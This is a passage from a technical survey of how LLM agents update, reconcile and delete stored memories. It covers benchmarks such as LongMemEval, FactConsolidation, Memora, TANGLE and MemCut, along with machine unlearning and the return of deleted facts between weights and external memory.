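On the strict measure, the interaction effect is $66.7 - 41.7 - 0 + 0 = 25$ percentage points, so each control helps more when the other is in place. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because an agent with only the read control can't pass while its store is wrong. On answers alone, the interaction is slightly negative (about −0.05). Adding the read control to the write control made the answers worse, though it made them slightly better with a 3-billion-parameter model. The reason to add the read control is therefore that it stops irrelevant records from affecting answers. With the write control in place, changing only irrelevant history altered 12.5% of answers without the read control and none with it.

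The test used a single sequence of 302 turns, and the researchers told the system what each message was meant to change. A deployed agent would have to infer this and would sometimes be wrong.

A read control can either exclude a forbidden record or lower its rank. In *Authority Before Utility*, Shu (2026) argues for exclusion. If $R_i$ is a record's relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m_i$ is 1 for a forbidden record and 0 otherwise, lowering the rank means sorting by

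$$R_i - \lambda m_i$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, an outdated Leeds record with the maximum relevance of 1 still scores 0.4 and outranks any permitted record with a lower score. In a test with Qwen3-8B, excluding records kept every forgotten value out of the answers, while lowering their rank kept out only 71%. Excluding them also didn't reduce the recall of current facts.

The set-up may partly explain the size of that gap. Each question had about 12 candidate records on average, and the prompt had room for 12, so a lower-ranked record often still reached the model. Shu designed the test as a replacement after the planned experiment failed its validity checks.

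Write controls can also stop deleted information from returning. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compares each new record with a protected fingerprint of the deleted value. It blocked exact copies, but it can't detect paraphrases and doesn't affect copies already in the store. Munirathinam's format can instead keep a new record out of search results until a human reviewer approves it.

### Removing bad records without losing good ones

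Sometimes the operator knows only that some of the memory is contaminated, and asks the agent to clean it up. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. On average, the agents removed or corrected the bad content in 86.3% of cases, kept every memory they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about three cases in ten, the agent removed or corrected the bad content but also lost something useful, which a test of deletion alone would count as a success.

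## Testing whether agents apply updates, conflicts and deletions

After the customer moves from Leeds to Lyon, the operator can learn little about the agent's memory from a single delivery. If the parcel goes to Leeds, the memory system may have failed to save the new address, the search may have missed it, or the model may have received it but not used it. Even if the parcel goes to Lyon, the old address may still be in the store and be retrieved for another question. Benchmarks for agent memory differ in how well they distinguish these cases.

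### Finding the step that failed

A test can locate a failure if it replaces one step at a time with a version known to work, and keeps the conversation, question, answering model, prompt and scoring the same. For the Lyon update, three runs would do:

1. The agent works normally and searches its own memory.
2. The tester skips the search and gives the model every record in the store that concerns the customer's address.
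3. The tester skips the store as well, and gives the model a correct record written by hand.

If the model fails in run 3, it can't use the new address even when it sees it. If it succeeds in run 3 but fails in run 2, the memory system wrote the address badly or not at all. If it succeeds in run 2 but fails in run 1, the problem is in the search. This diagnosis can be wrong because run 2 may also supply the old address, and a model that can use one clean record may choose wrongly between two. The handwritten set in run 3 should therefore include some distracting records.

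For a deletion, run 2 matters most because it shows whether the store still supports the answer. A deletion test also needs a comparison agent that never had the information, since a model can sometimes guess a city or infer it from other information.

### Two values for one fact

A typical update question comes from *LongMemEval*, a 2024 benchmark of chat assistants' memory of long conversations. A user says that a coffee chain's gold rewards level requires 125 stars, and in a later session corrects this to 120. The assistant is then asked how many stars the user needs.

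In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this question to compare two small models they had trained to manage an agent's memory. With one model's memory, the agent answered 125. The store of facts still contained 125 stars, and the log of events contained a correction "to 125 stars". These records show that the error occurred when the model wrote to memory, whereas the answer alone would have shown only that there was an error.

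On LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, the full system with a 4-billion-parameter memory manager scored 67.2%. The same model scored 54.1% without the training or the links from each memory to the original conversation. The percentages imply about 61 questions, so the difference is eight answers. Across all question types, the best score in the main comparison was 83%, from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, prompted to manage the memory. Qwen3.7-Max answered the questions for all these systems.

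### Following the newest statement

In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) included a test with more contradictions, called FactConsolidation, in their benchmark MemoryAgentBench. They took pairs of facts from MQuAKE, the set of chained questions described earlier, each with a true fact and an invented replacement. They put these into numbered lists of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, with the replacement always after the original. In the prompt, they told the agent that newer facts have larger numbers and that it must resolve conflicts by finding the newest. Each question needs either one fact or a chain of them.

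The scores below are for the longest list. All rows except the first come from the paper's 2026 conference version. HippoRAG-v2, Mem0, Zep and the keyword search used GPT-4o-mini to write answers.

| System | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple last-write rule (explained below) | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the list | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, with room for about half the list | 60% | 5% |
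| HippoRAG-v2 (a graph of linked facts) | 54% | 5% |
| Keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the list. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of the chained questions correctly with the shortest list, but only 14% with a list of 32,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues call the ability they test "selective forgetting" and conclude that current memory systems are poor at it.

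### What does a low score mean?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, questioned that conclusion. Their concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. They wrote a program that follows the benchmark's own rule without any language model:

1. Match each statement against 35 sentence patterns and extract its subject, relation and object. "The capital of India is New Delhi" becomes (India, capital, New Delhi).
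2. For each subject and relation, keep only the statement with the largest number.
3. Find the entity named in the question and follow up to six links from it to an answer.

They developed the program on the shortest list, then ran it unchanged on all four lists. It answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly, including 94.0% of those that need one fact and 66.5% of those that need a chain of facts. When it kept the first statement about each fact instead of the last, it got 526 of those 642 wrong, so the questions depend on the order of the statements. But most of them require only careful record-keeping and following links.

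In 78 of the 158 failures, the expected answer could be reached from the newest statements, and the program probably followed a wrong path. In 13, it failed to interpret a statement it needed. In the other 67, the expected answer could be reached only through statements that later ones had replaced.

One of these cases concerns Rogério Ceni, a Brazilian footballer, and asks for the capital of the country where his sport began. According to the list, that country is India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi, and statement 341 changes it to Grosseto, a town in Italy. Under the benchmark's rule the answer is Grosseto, but the answer key has New Delhi, so an agent that applied the update correctly would lose the point. Of the 67 cases, 60 are chained questions, and those 60 make up about a third of the chained questions on the longest list.

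Pakhomov and Nijkamp then ran three systems on all 800 questions and sorted the results by type:

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keyword search with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the rule (642) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Answer key reachable only through replaced statements (67) | 10.4% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| All (800) | 75.0% | 74.1% | 35.6% |

The 67 questions produced 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, but they are mostly long chains from long lists, which are hard anyway. Among chained questions on the longest list, Pro answered only 4 of the 36 that the rule solves and 1 of the 34 with an unreachable answer, so the faulty answer key explains little of its low score there. Its largest group of errors was 98 failures on questions that the rule solves, 61 of them on the longest list.

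For 496 questions, the keyword-search agent retrieved every statement that the program had used, but it answered only 262 of these questions correctly. The other 234 failures therefore happened after retrieval. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined only final answers, so they can't say whether the model picked the older statement, failed to follow the chain or made some other mistake. They also didn't run any memory system that rewrites what it stores, such as Mem0, on individual questions.

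So a low score on this test can come from the length of the list, the chaining or the answer key. A high score doesn't show that a memory system has removed outdated statements, because the Gemini models answered at least 90% of the single-fact questions correctly with every outdated statement still in their context. Their scores are good evidence that a model can choose the newer of two statements.

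### Answers that don't come from memory

The answering model may also have learned the true fact in training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about which language Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, spoke. The expected answer was the invented one, French, but Qwen3.7-Max could detect the conflict and answer German, even with the invented fact in its context. Here context and weights compete again, and a memory that correctly supplied the invented fact would look faulty. Wang and colleagues therefore left the chained questions out of their evaluation.

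They don't report how often this happened. Qwen3.7-Max scored from 15% to 66% on the single-fact questions depending on the memory system, so its own knowledge can't have decided most answers. The example is also ambiguous, because FactConsolidation normally lists the true fact before the invented one, and "German" could have come from that outdated record instead of the model's own knowledge. A test built on invented people would prevent the model from answering from its own knowledge, but it could still answer from an outdated record.

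The benchmark's official scoring method accepts any response that contains the expected answer. A response that gives the capital as "New Delhi or Grosseto" would therefore pass, even though the agent hasn't resolved the conflict. Wang and colleagues replaced this method with a language model that judges each answer.

Changing the answering model can also change which memory system looks best, so a result for one system holds only for the model it was tested with. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared 11 ways of storing memory, keeping the histories, prompts and answering model the same within each comparison. On MemoryAgentBench's conflict questions, a graph of entities and relations scored 44% with Qwen3-8B, against 24% to 34% for the alternatives. With Qwen3-32B, the graph scored 31% and the alternatives scored 17% to 32%, so the graph's lead of at least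 10 points disappeared.

### Counting outdated memories against the agent

LongMemEval's update questions involve at most two revisions, according to *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026). An assistant that has served someone for months faces many more. The paper's own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, answering a question requires accounting for 14.8 updates or deletions on average, and up to 94.

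Each question has a list of current facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated ones that it must leave out. Let $P$ be the share of required facts that the answer includes, and $A$ the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The score, called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy or FAMA, is

$$\mathrm{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda(1-A)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{outdated}}}{N_{\text{required}} + N_{\text{outdated}}}$$

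where $N_{\text{required}}$ and $N_{\text{outdated}}$ are the lengths of the two lists. Suppose that a question about the customer's address requires Lyon and forbids Leeds, so $\lambda = 1/2$. An answer with only Lyon scores 1, and one with both cities scores $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$. An answer with only Leeds scores 0, but so does one with neither city, although the first would misdirect a parcel and the second would merely prompt a question. The penalty also shrinks when the list of required facts is long. If an answer has to include four facts and avoid one, repeating the outdated fact costs only 0.2.

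Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and four language models that read as much of the history as fitted into their context. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

| System | Recall, one week | Recall, one quarter | Reasoning, one week | Reasoning, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
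| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no memory system | 27.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2, no memory system | 25.3 | 23.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The memory systems did much better on recall even though they all used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, to write the answers. A stronger answering model might raise their reasoning scores, but Uddin and colleagues didn't test this.

The penalty for outdated facts can change which system scores higher. In the monthly version, the combined score for all three tasks (the third is giving recommendations) is out of 300. MemoryOS scored 112.8 before the penalty and Nemori scored 105.4. After the penalty, MemoryOS scored 84.4 and Nemori 90.0.

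As the history grew from a week to three months, the average penalty for memory systems rose from 18.2 to 29.5 points on the same scale. For language models without extended reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to the limits of the context window, because the models had lost much of the history, including the outdated facts. A small penalty may therefore mean only that the old information is no longer in the model's context window.

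They also examined 75 errors by hand, 25 for each task. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors. So even on a benchmark designed to catch outdated memories, the agent more often failed because it had not found enough of the current ones.

### Conflicts with no single right answer

All these tests assume that the newest statement is correct, but the records don't always show which statement is correct. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks which documents to gather before filing an insurance claim for damaged equipment. The agent's memory contains a written policy and a spoken exception to it, and nothing shows whether the exception has any authority. If the agent picks either one, the user could lose the claim.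 A better response would be to keep all the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing.

Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 such cases. In 227, sources disagree, as in the insurance example. In 193, a preference depends on circumstances that the request doesn't mention, and in 121 a habit keeps changing. Several responses can be appropriate, so the scoring is based on whether the agent noticed the conflict, explained it, expressed suitable confidence, asked for the missing information and stayed faithful to the records.

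TANGLE includes a version of run 3. In one track, the model receives a prepared set of 8 to 11 relevant memories and 6 distracting ones. In the other, a memory system has to extract the same information from about 64 conversations per person. Models noticed conflicts in the prepared set more reliably than they adjusted their confidence or asked a useful question. With extracted memories, they did worse at every step, starting with noticing conflicts. The memory systems had often kept the facts but dropped the circumstances, dates and sources needed to interpret them.

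The comparison doesn't fully separate writing from searching, because both happen in the second track. It does suggest a drawback to keeping only one current value per fact. If the customer uses an address in Leeds on weekdays and one in Lyon at weekends, a system that always overwrites will keep only the one she mentioned last. Yang and colleagues found that fixed rules for resolving conflicts were inadequate for such cases.

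### What a reader can still work out

Deletion tests face the opposite problem, because a wrong answer may only mean that the search missed a surviving record. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into fifteen long fictional conversations and measured native and residual recovery. *Native recovery* is how often the model answers a question about the secret using the agent's ordinary search. *Residual recovery*, which corresponds to run 2, is how often the same model answers when the researchers give it every surviving record from the secret's disclosure or its supporting messages.

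In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the user's company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. One message states this outright. Other messages together imply it through four facts: that the company hired the firm, who owns it, who the owner is married to, and what her husband's job is. Two messages support each fact, and none reveals the secret alone.

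Deleting the outright statement is therefore not enough. Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, $X$ the messages deleted, and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of smallest sets of other messages that together imply it. The deletion succeeds if

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

It must remove the statement and at least one message from every combination that reveals the secret. Here, deleting both messages that support any one step would be enough. On average, a secret has about eight supporting messages, and deleting the right three is enough.

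Zhang and colleagues tested all 20 combinations of five memory designs and four models. The middle columns below show one combination, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a store that keeps every message unchanged.

| What they deleted | Native recovery, one system | Residual recovery, one system | Native recovery, all 20 | Residual recovery, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100% | 48–96% | 94–100% |
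| The statement and every record derived from it | 59.9% | 98.2% | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages that best match the request | 22.6% | 60.1% | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages that the model picks from the best twenty | 10.3% | 44.3% | 4–33% | 39–76% |

Deletion by provenance, in the second row, leaves nearly every secret recoverable because the user wrote the supporting messages independently, as the customer did with the remark about Leeds Town Hall.

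The two measures move apart as cleanup continues. Zhang and colleagues express the gap as a share of residual recovery:

$$\text{hidden-risk share} = \frac{\text{residual} - \text{native}}{\text{residual}}$$

For the system in the middle columns, this rose from 5% before any deletion to $(44.3-10.3)/44.3 = 77\%$ at the end. Cleanup finds messages by searching for the deletion request, and ordinary questions use the same search engine. If a message is hard to find with that search engine, the cleanup misses it, and so does anyone who later checks the result.

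For the same reason, poor search can look like good forgetting. Two designs stored the same unchanged messages, but one retrieved whole conversations and the other retrieved single messages. After the statement was deleted, native recovery was 17% to 29% for the design that retrieved whole conversations and 57% to 60% for the one that retrieved single messages. Residual recovery was 96% to 99% for both.

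Deleting more of what the search had already found didn't help much. In a smaller test with 144 secrets, the model deleted ten messages chosen from the search's top twenty, which left 52.1% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting all twenty left 50.7% recoverable and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Choosing ten from the top sixty left 39.6% recoverable and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages than choosing ten from the top twenty. In the case of the financial officer's wife, the top twenty contained one supporting message for each of two steps. The model deleted both, but neither step was broken. It succeeded only when it could choose from the top fifty.

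Residual recovery is a demanding standard, since the researchers give the model exactly the records it needs. A colleague asking the assistant a question would not have that help, though someone who obtained the database and searched it patiently might get close. The researchers also built artificial trails, with several redundant routes to each secret. The controls rule out guessing, because the model recovered nothing from the question alone, from the best single supporting message, or after the researchers had removed all the marked messages.

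### Comparison with an agent that never knew

In their benchmark AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues run each case twice. One agent receives a secret code and builds a summary of its memory, and the original record is then deleted. A comparison agent goes through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the secret.

When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed it in 68% of 200 cases, while the twin never produced it. The model revealed the code in 64% of a second set of 200 cases with different names and codes. The summary was a word-for-word copy of the records, so the model saw the full code. A summary that a model had written in its own words might retain less. The twin had almost no chance of guessing a random code, so the comparison with it would matter more for a secret that is easier to guess, such as a home city.

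The benchmark separately scores whether the agent reconstructs the secret, whether the secret goes back into memory (a write-back), and whether a new session reveals it again. An agent can disclose a secret without saving it, and a later session can disclose it even if it wasn't saved again, because the old summary still exists. To measure the effect of the write-back, Saleh and colleagues copied the state of agents that had just revealed a code and let only some of the copies save it. With Qwen, a new session revealed the code in 64 of 76 cases without the write-back and in all 76 with it. For Mistral and Phi-3, the average effect ranged from a 5-point drop to a 7-point rise. Stopping write-backs therefore helps with some models, but most later disclosures came from what the deletion had left behind.

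The required format of the answer could reverse these results. In one version, the prompt asked for the code in one field of the reply, but the scoring program looked in another. Mistral and Phi-3 then scored zero on reconstruction, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. The same mismatch in the later session made Qwen seem less likely to reveal the code after saving it. The official count fell from 72 to 55 of the 76 cases, but all 76 replies contained the code whether or not it had been saved. An operator who tests a deletion should therefore search the agent's full replies as well as the field meant for the answer.

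### Coverage of the benchmarks

None of these benchmarks edits the model's weights as part of the test, and none changes the KV cache separately from the text.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Which stores it varies | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (update questions) | Whether the answer uses the later of two values | External memory | How the agent copes with many revisions; whether the old value is still stored |
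| FactConsolidation | Whether the agent follows the newest of several numbered statements, singly or in chains | Context or external memory, at four lengths | Whether the agent forgot anything; whether it followed the rule on the 67 questions with an unreachable answer |
| Memora | Whether answers include current facts and leave out old ones, over a week to a quarter | Context or external memory | Whether an outdated fact is gone or merely out of view; which step failed, without reading individual errors |
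| TANGLE | How the agent responds when its records can't settle a question | Prepared memories in the context, or external memory | Whether writing or searching lost the missing details |
| MemCut | Whether a reader can work out a secret after its deletion | External memory: five designs, three levels of cleanup | How often real conversations leave such trails; how much the cleanup harms other tasks |
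| AfterDeleteBench | Whether a deleted code comes back, returns to memory and reappears in a new session | External memory: raw records, summaries and separate parts, with or without a write filter | How summaries in a model's own words behave; whether the agent reveals a secret in paraphrase |

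## Deleting the same information from memory and weights

If the customer asks the shop to forget where she lived, deleting her records and everything derived from them may not be enough, because an adapter trained on the shop's past conversations could still link her to Leeds.

Some systems put memories into the weights on purpose. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) trains selected records into the model, then erases each one from external memory once the model can answer questions about it unaided. If someone later asked to have that information deleted, external memory would hold no record to delete. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) store a user's facts in an adapter and train a small controller to decide how long to keep each one. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed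 agents avoid storing memories in weights, partly because facts are hard to find or delete there.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers call that data the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. The usual standard is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact unlearning, which guarantees a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one, from inexact unlearning, which approximates it with less computation.

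A model can meet this standard and still guess the deleted information from other facts. For example, a retrained model might still guess that a customer who walks to work past Leeds Town Hall lives in Leeds. Yao and colleagues applied the same standard to a whole agent by comparing it with one that had never received the deleted information.

The shop may be able to afford exact unlearning. If only the adapter was trained on the customer's messages, the shop can discard it and train a new one on the remaining conversations. Inexact methods matter more when the information is in the main weights, which are far too expensive to retrain for each request.

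### Backflow in both directions

Deleted information can return to one store from another that still holds it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow.

Deleted information can return from memory to the model through ordinary retrieval. If the shop replaces its adapter but overlooks the July summary, the harness retrieves the summary and the model again reads that the customer lives in northern England. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even exact unlearning can't prevent this, since a model can learn from its prompt something it never saw in training. It can also rebuild a concept from related knowledge. A model that has unlearned "tiger" can still reason about tigers if someone describes one as a big, striped cat.

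Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, using outside sources instead of the agent's own memory. On questions about public figures, unlearning lowered a model's score from 57.7 to 44.6, but giving the unlearned model tools such as web search raised it to 68.6. The original model scored 74.6 with the same tools, so unlearning lowered the score by 13 points without tools but by only 6 with them. On questions about copyrighted books, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

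An operator can't delete information from the web, so Chen and colleagues trained the model not to look up the forgotten facts. Its score with tools on the public-figure questions fell from 68.6 to 47.5, and its score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

Backflow from the weights to memory takes more steps. The operator cleans the database, but the model still associates the customer with Leeds and mentions the city in a delivery plan. The agent saves the plan, and the next session retrieves it like any other record. A provenance graph wouldn't connect this plan to the deleted message, because the message was no longer in the context when the model wrote the plan.

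How often this happens depends first on whether the weights can supply the fact. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They deleted facts from the database and asked about them with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests. With retrieval on, it did so in 0.7% to 13.6% of tests, depending on the database, mostly because similar entries remained. For example, a database with no entry for the capital of the United States might still list Washington as the seat of the US government.

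Even with the full database, the model answered only between a third and just under half of the questions correctly. Still, the result suggests that developers can largely prevent backflow from the weights by keeping facts out of them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports a similar finding for a related model. After the relevant entries were deleted from the database, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers to the forgotten questions from those of a model that had never had the data.

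### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues propose a method for agents that may hold the information in both places, called Synchronized Backflow Unlearning. It handles a deletion request in this order:

1. Add the records' identifiers to a blocklist, so that searches stop returning them.
2. Delete the records, along with any derived records that have no other support.
3. Train the weights to give uninformative answers about the deleted items.

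The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F\, T^2\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{D_F}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{D_F} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_R$, which is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability. The second term measures how far the model's predictions $p_\theta$ on the forget set $D_F$ are from those of an untrained reference model $p_{\theta_0}$ with random weights. The coefficient $\lambda_F$ sets the importance of forgetting, and the temperature $T$ flattens both sets of predictions before the comparison.

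A simpler method, gradient ascent, increases the loss on the forget set. Wang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent tends to make a model confidently wrong and damages other knowledge, whereas their loss makes the model uncertain. Their method still needs careful tuning. On one dataset, the best setting gave 90% accuracy on test questions, but raising $\lambda_F$ to 3 or more cut this to 66%.

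Deletion from memory comes first so that the deleted records can't enter the model's context during training. If the agent could still retrieve the Leeds record, the training might teach the model the fact it was meant to remove. This reasoning is plausible, but the reported ablations don't test the order, because they leave out one of the two stores and never reverse the sequence. Training the weights also covers a gap in the blocklist, which holds identifiers and so wouldn't catch a new record that the agent wrote from information still in its weights.

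Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with an external memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows results for forgetting 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column measures how well an attacker can tell from the model's losses whether a question was in its training data, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What they cleaned | Accuracy on questions to forget | Accuracy on test questions | Attacker's success |
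|---|---|---|---|
| Neither store | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both memory and weights gave the best result in every column. The attacker's success fell by 0.016 with memory cleaning alone, by 0.054 with weight training alone and by 0.085 with both, which is only 0.015 more than the sum of the two separate reductions. On a second dataset, with 1,000 questions to forget, all the competing methods also brought the attacker's success to within 0.01 of chance.

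The drop in accuracy to 73% is doubtful evidence that the unlearning worked. Before unlearning, the model did no better on the 100 questions it was meant to forget than on test questions, so a model retrained without those 100 would probably also have scored around 90% on them. Compared with that retrained model, the method appears to have removed more than the effect of those questions.

### How strong is the evidence for backflow?

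The table shows little sign of backflow. If memory were restoring the forgotten answers, the agent with cleaned weights and uncleaned memory should have scored much higher on the forgotten questions than the agent with both cleaned. It scored only 1.3 points higher, which is within the variation between runs.

In a separate test, an agent stored medical questions and answers, used them and then received a deletion request. Its searches found all of the targeted items before the deletion and none afterwards. This shows that the memory deletion worked, but not whether the weights would have refilled the memory without the additional training. For evidence of the loop between weights and memory, Wang and colleagues rely on a diagnostic case study. They also used public exam questions, which are a poor substitute for a private fact about one patient.

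Saleh and colleagues measured write-backs of secret codes that were never in the weights, so their results don't fill this gap. The evidence that outside text can restore unlearned facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that weights refill a clean memory. Each step in that refilling is plausible, but none of these experiments measures how often an agent completes all of them.

### *Can Agents Truly Forget?*

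A larger experiment shows how much else a model can lose when it unlearns. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They started with two 8-billion-parameter models trained on all the authors, and tried to remove ten of them. Three methods changed the weights:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
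- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the forget set, but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.
- Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model, with less force as they become rarer.

They then tested each model alone, with memories from Mem0, with a search tool that read local files, and with both. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Each cell gives the score on the 200 questions to forget, followed by the score on the 3,800 to retain.

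| Model | Method | Alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| | KL minimisation | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| | NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
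| | KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| | NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

No method removed the ten authors cleanly. On Llama, NPO lowered the score on forgotten questions by 23 points, but it also lowered the score on retained ones by 16. The other two methods did little damage because they removed little. On Qwen, KL minimisation was barely selective, lowering the score on forgotten questions by 27 points and on retained ones by 24. The study compares these models with the originals but doesn't report scores for a model retrained without the ten authors, so it is unclear how low the score on forgotten questions should have been.

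With memory present, the score on forgotten questions rose in five of six cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the weights. But according to a caption in their paper, the memory held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, it couldn't have returned the deleted facts. The scores fit the caption better, because memory added an average of 22 points on retained questions and only 4 on forgotten ones. Notes about other authors may have helped the models phrase their answers like the correct ones, which would raise a score based on shared words.

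In one example, however, Qwen was asked about the early life of an author it was meant to forget. It correctly said that the author's mother was a zoologist when it had access to memory, but left this out when it didn't. The memory may have contained the fact after all, or the weights may have contained it and the retrieved text helped Qwen recall it. Wang and colleagues include the second possibility in their definition of backflow.

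Adding search alone made forgetting look more successful than it was, because scores fell on both sets of questions for every model and method. Qwen returned an empty answer in 24% to 58% of cases. On Qwen, KL minimisation had the lowest score of the three methods on forgotten questions when the model worked alone, but the highest with memory and search. The model used the search tool on only 0.5% of those questions, so search results can't explain most of the rise from 30.1 to 36.9. Having the tool available may have changed how the model answered.

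### The same problem inside training

Correcting one store and leaving its partner unchanged can also cause trouble during training. An optimizer is the algorithm that decides how to change a model's parameters after each new piece of data, and many optimizers keep information from earlier steps. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, studied one called online L-BFGS. It stores its most recent $\tau$ "curvature pairs", which record how the slope of the loss changed as the parameters moved. If $w_t$ is the parameter vector and $Z_t$ the stored pairs, the next change has the direction

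$$d_t = -H_{Z_t}\,\nabla \ell_t(w_t)$$

where $\nabla \ell_t$ is the current slope of the loss and $H_{Z_t}$ a matrix that the optimizer builds from the stored pairs. The direction depends on both components. If an operator corrects $w_t$ for a deletion but leaves $Z_t$ alone, the optimizer combines new parameters with curvature from the old history. Neither the original training nor training without the deleted data would have produced that pair.

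Waiting for the old pairs to drop out doesn't solve this. After $\tau$ more steps, none of the stored pairs comes directly from the deleted data, but the optimizer computed them from parameters that this data had already changed, much as an agent writes new memories from old ones.

Stewart compared several corrections with an optimizer that had never processed the deleted data. The table shows each correction's total distance from that optimizer over the following updates, divided by the distance with no correction. Values below 1 are improvements.

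| Correction | Median | Mean | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 0.97 | 17.0 | 0% |
| Reset the curvature pairs only | 1.08 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Retrain both on the last $\tau$ data points | 1.00 | 0.63 | 33% |
| Retrain both on the last $5\tau$ data points | 0.00 | 0.40 | 56% |

Correcting only the parameters usually helped slightly, but occasionally did so much harm that the average result was 17 times worse than doing nothing. Resetting the curvature pairs removed useful information along with the contaminated pairs. The parameters still reflected the deleted data, so this wasn't exact unlearning, and it beat doing nothing in only 37% of configurations. Exact recovery required rebuilding both components from the same edited history, as selective replay does for a running agent.

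These were synthetic problems with 25 parameters and a single lowest point, and language models normally train with other optimizers, so the size of the errors may not carry over to them. But any optimizer that keeps information from past data can end up with a mismatched pair. The shop would face this problem if it kept training one adapter as conversations arrived and saved the optimizer's state between rounds. Starting each round with a fresh optimizer would avoid the mismatch, but the adapter would still contain whatever it had learned from the deleted messages.

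## How the effects of an edit spread through later turns

Suppose the delivery agent wrongly tells a customer that the shop doesn't deliver on Saturdays. The memory system may save this statement. The customer may also believe it and ask for a weekday slot, so the conversation continues from a false premise. An operator who notices the error a few turns later may have to correct both the saved memory and the customer's belief.

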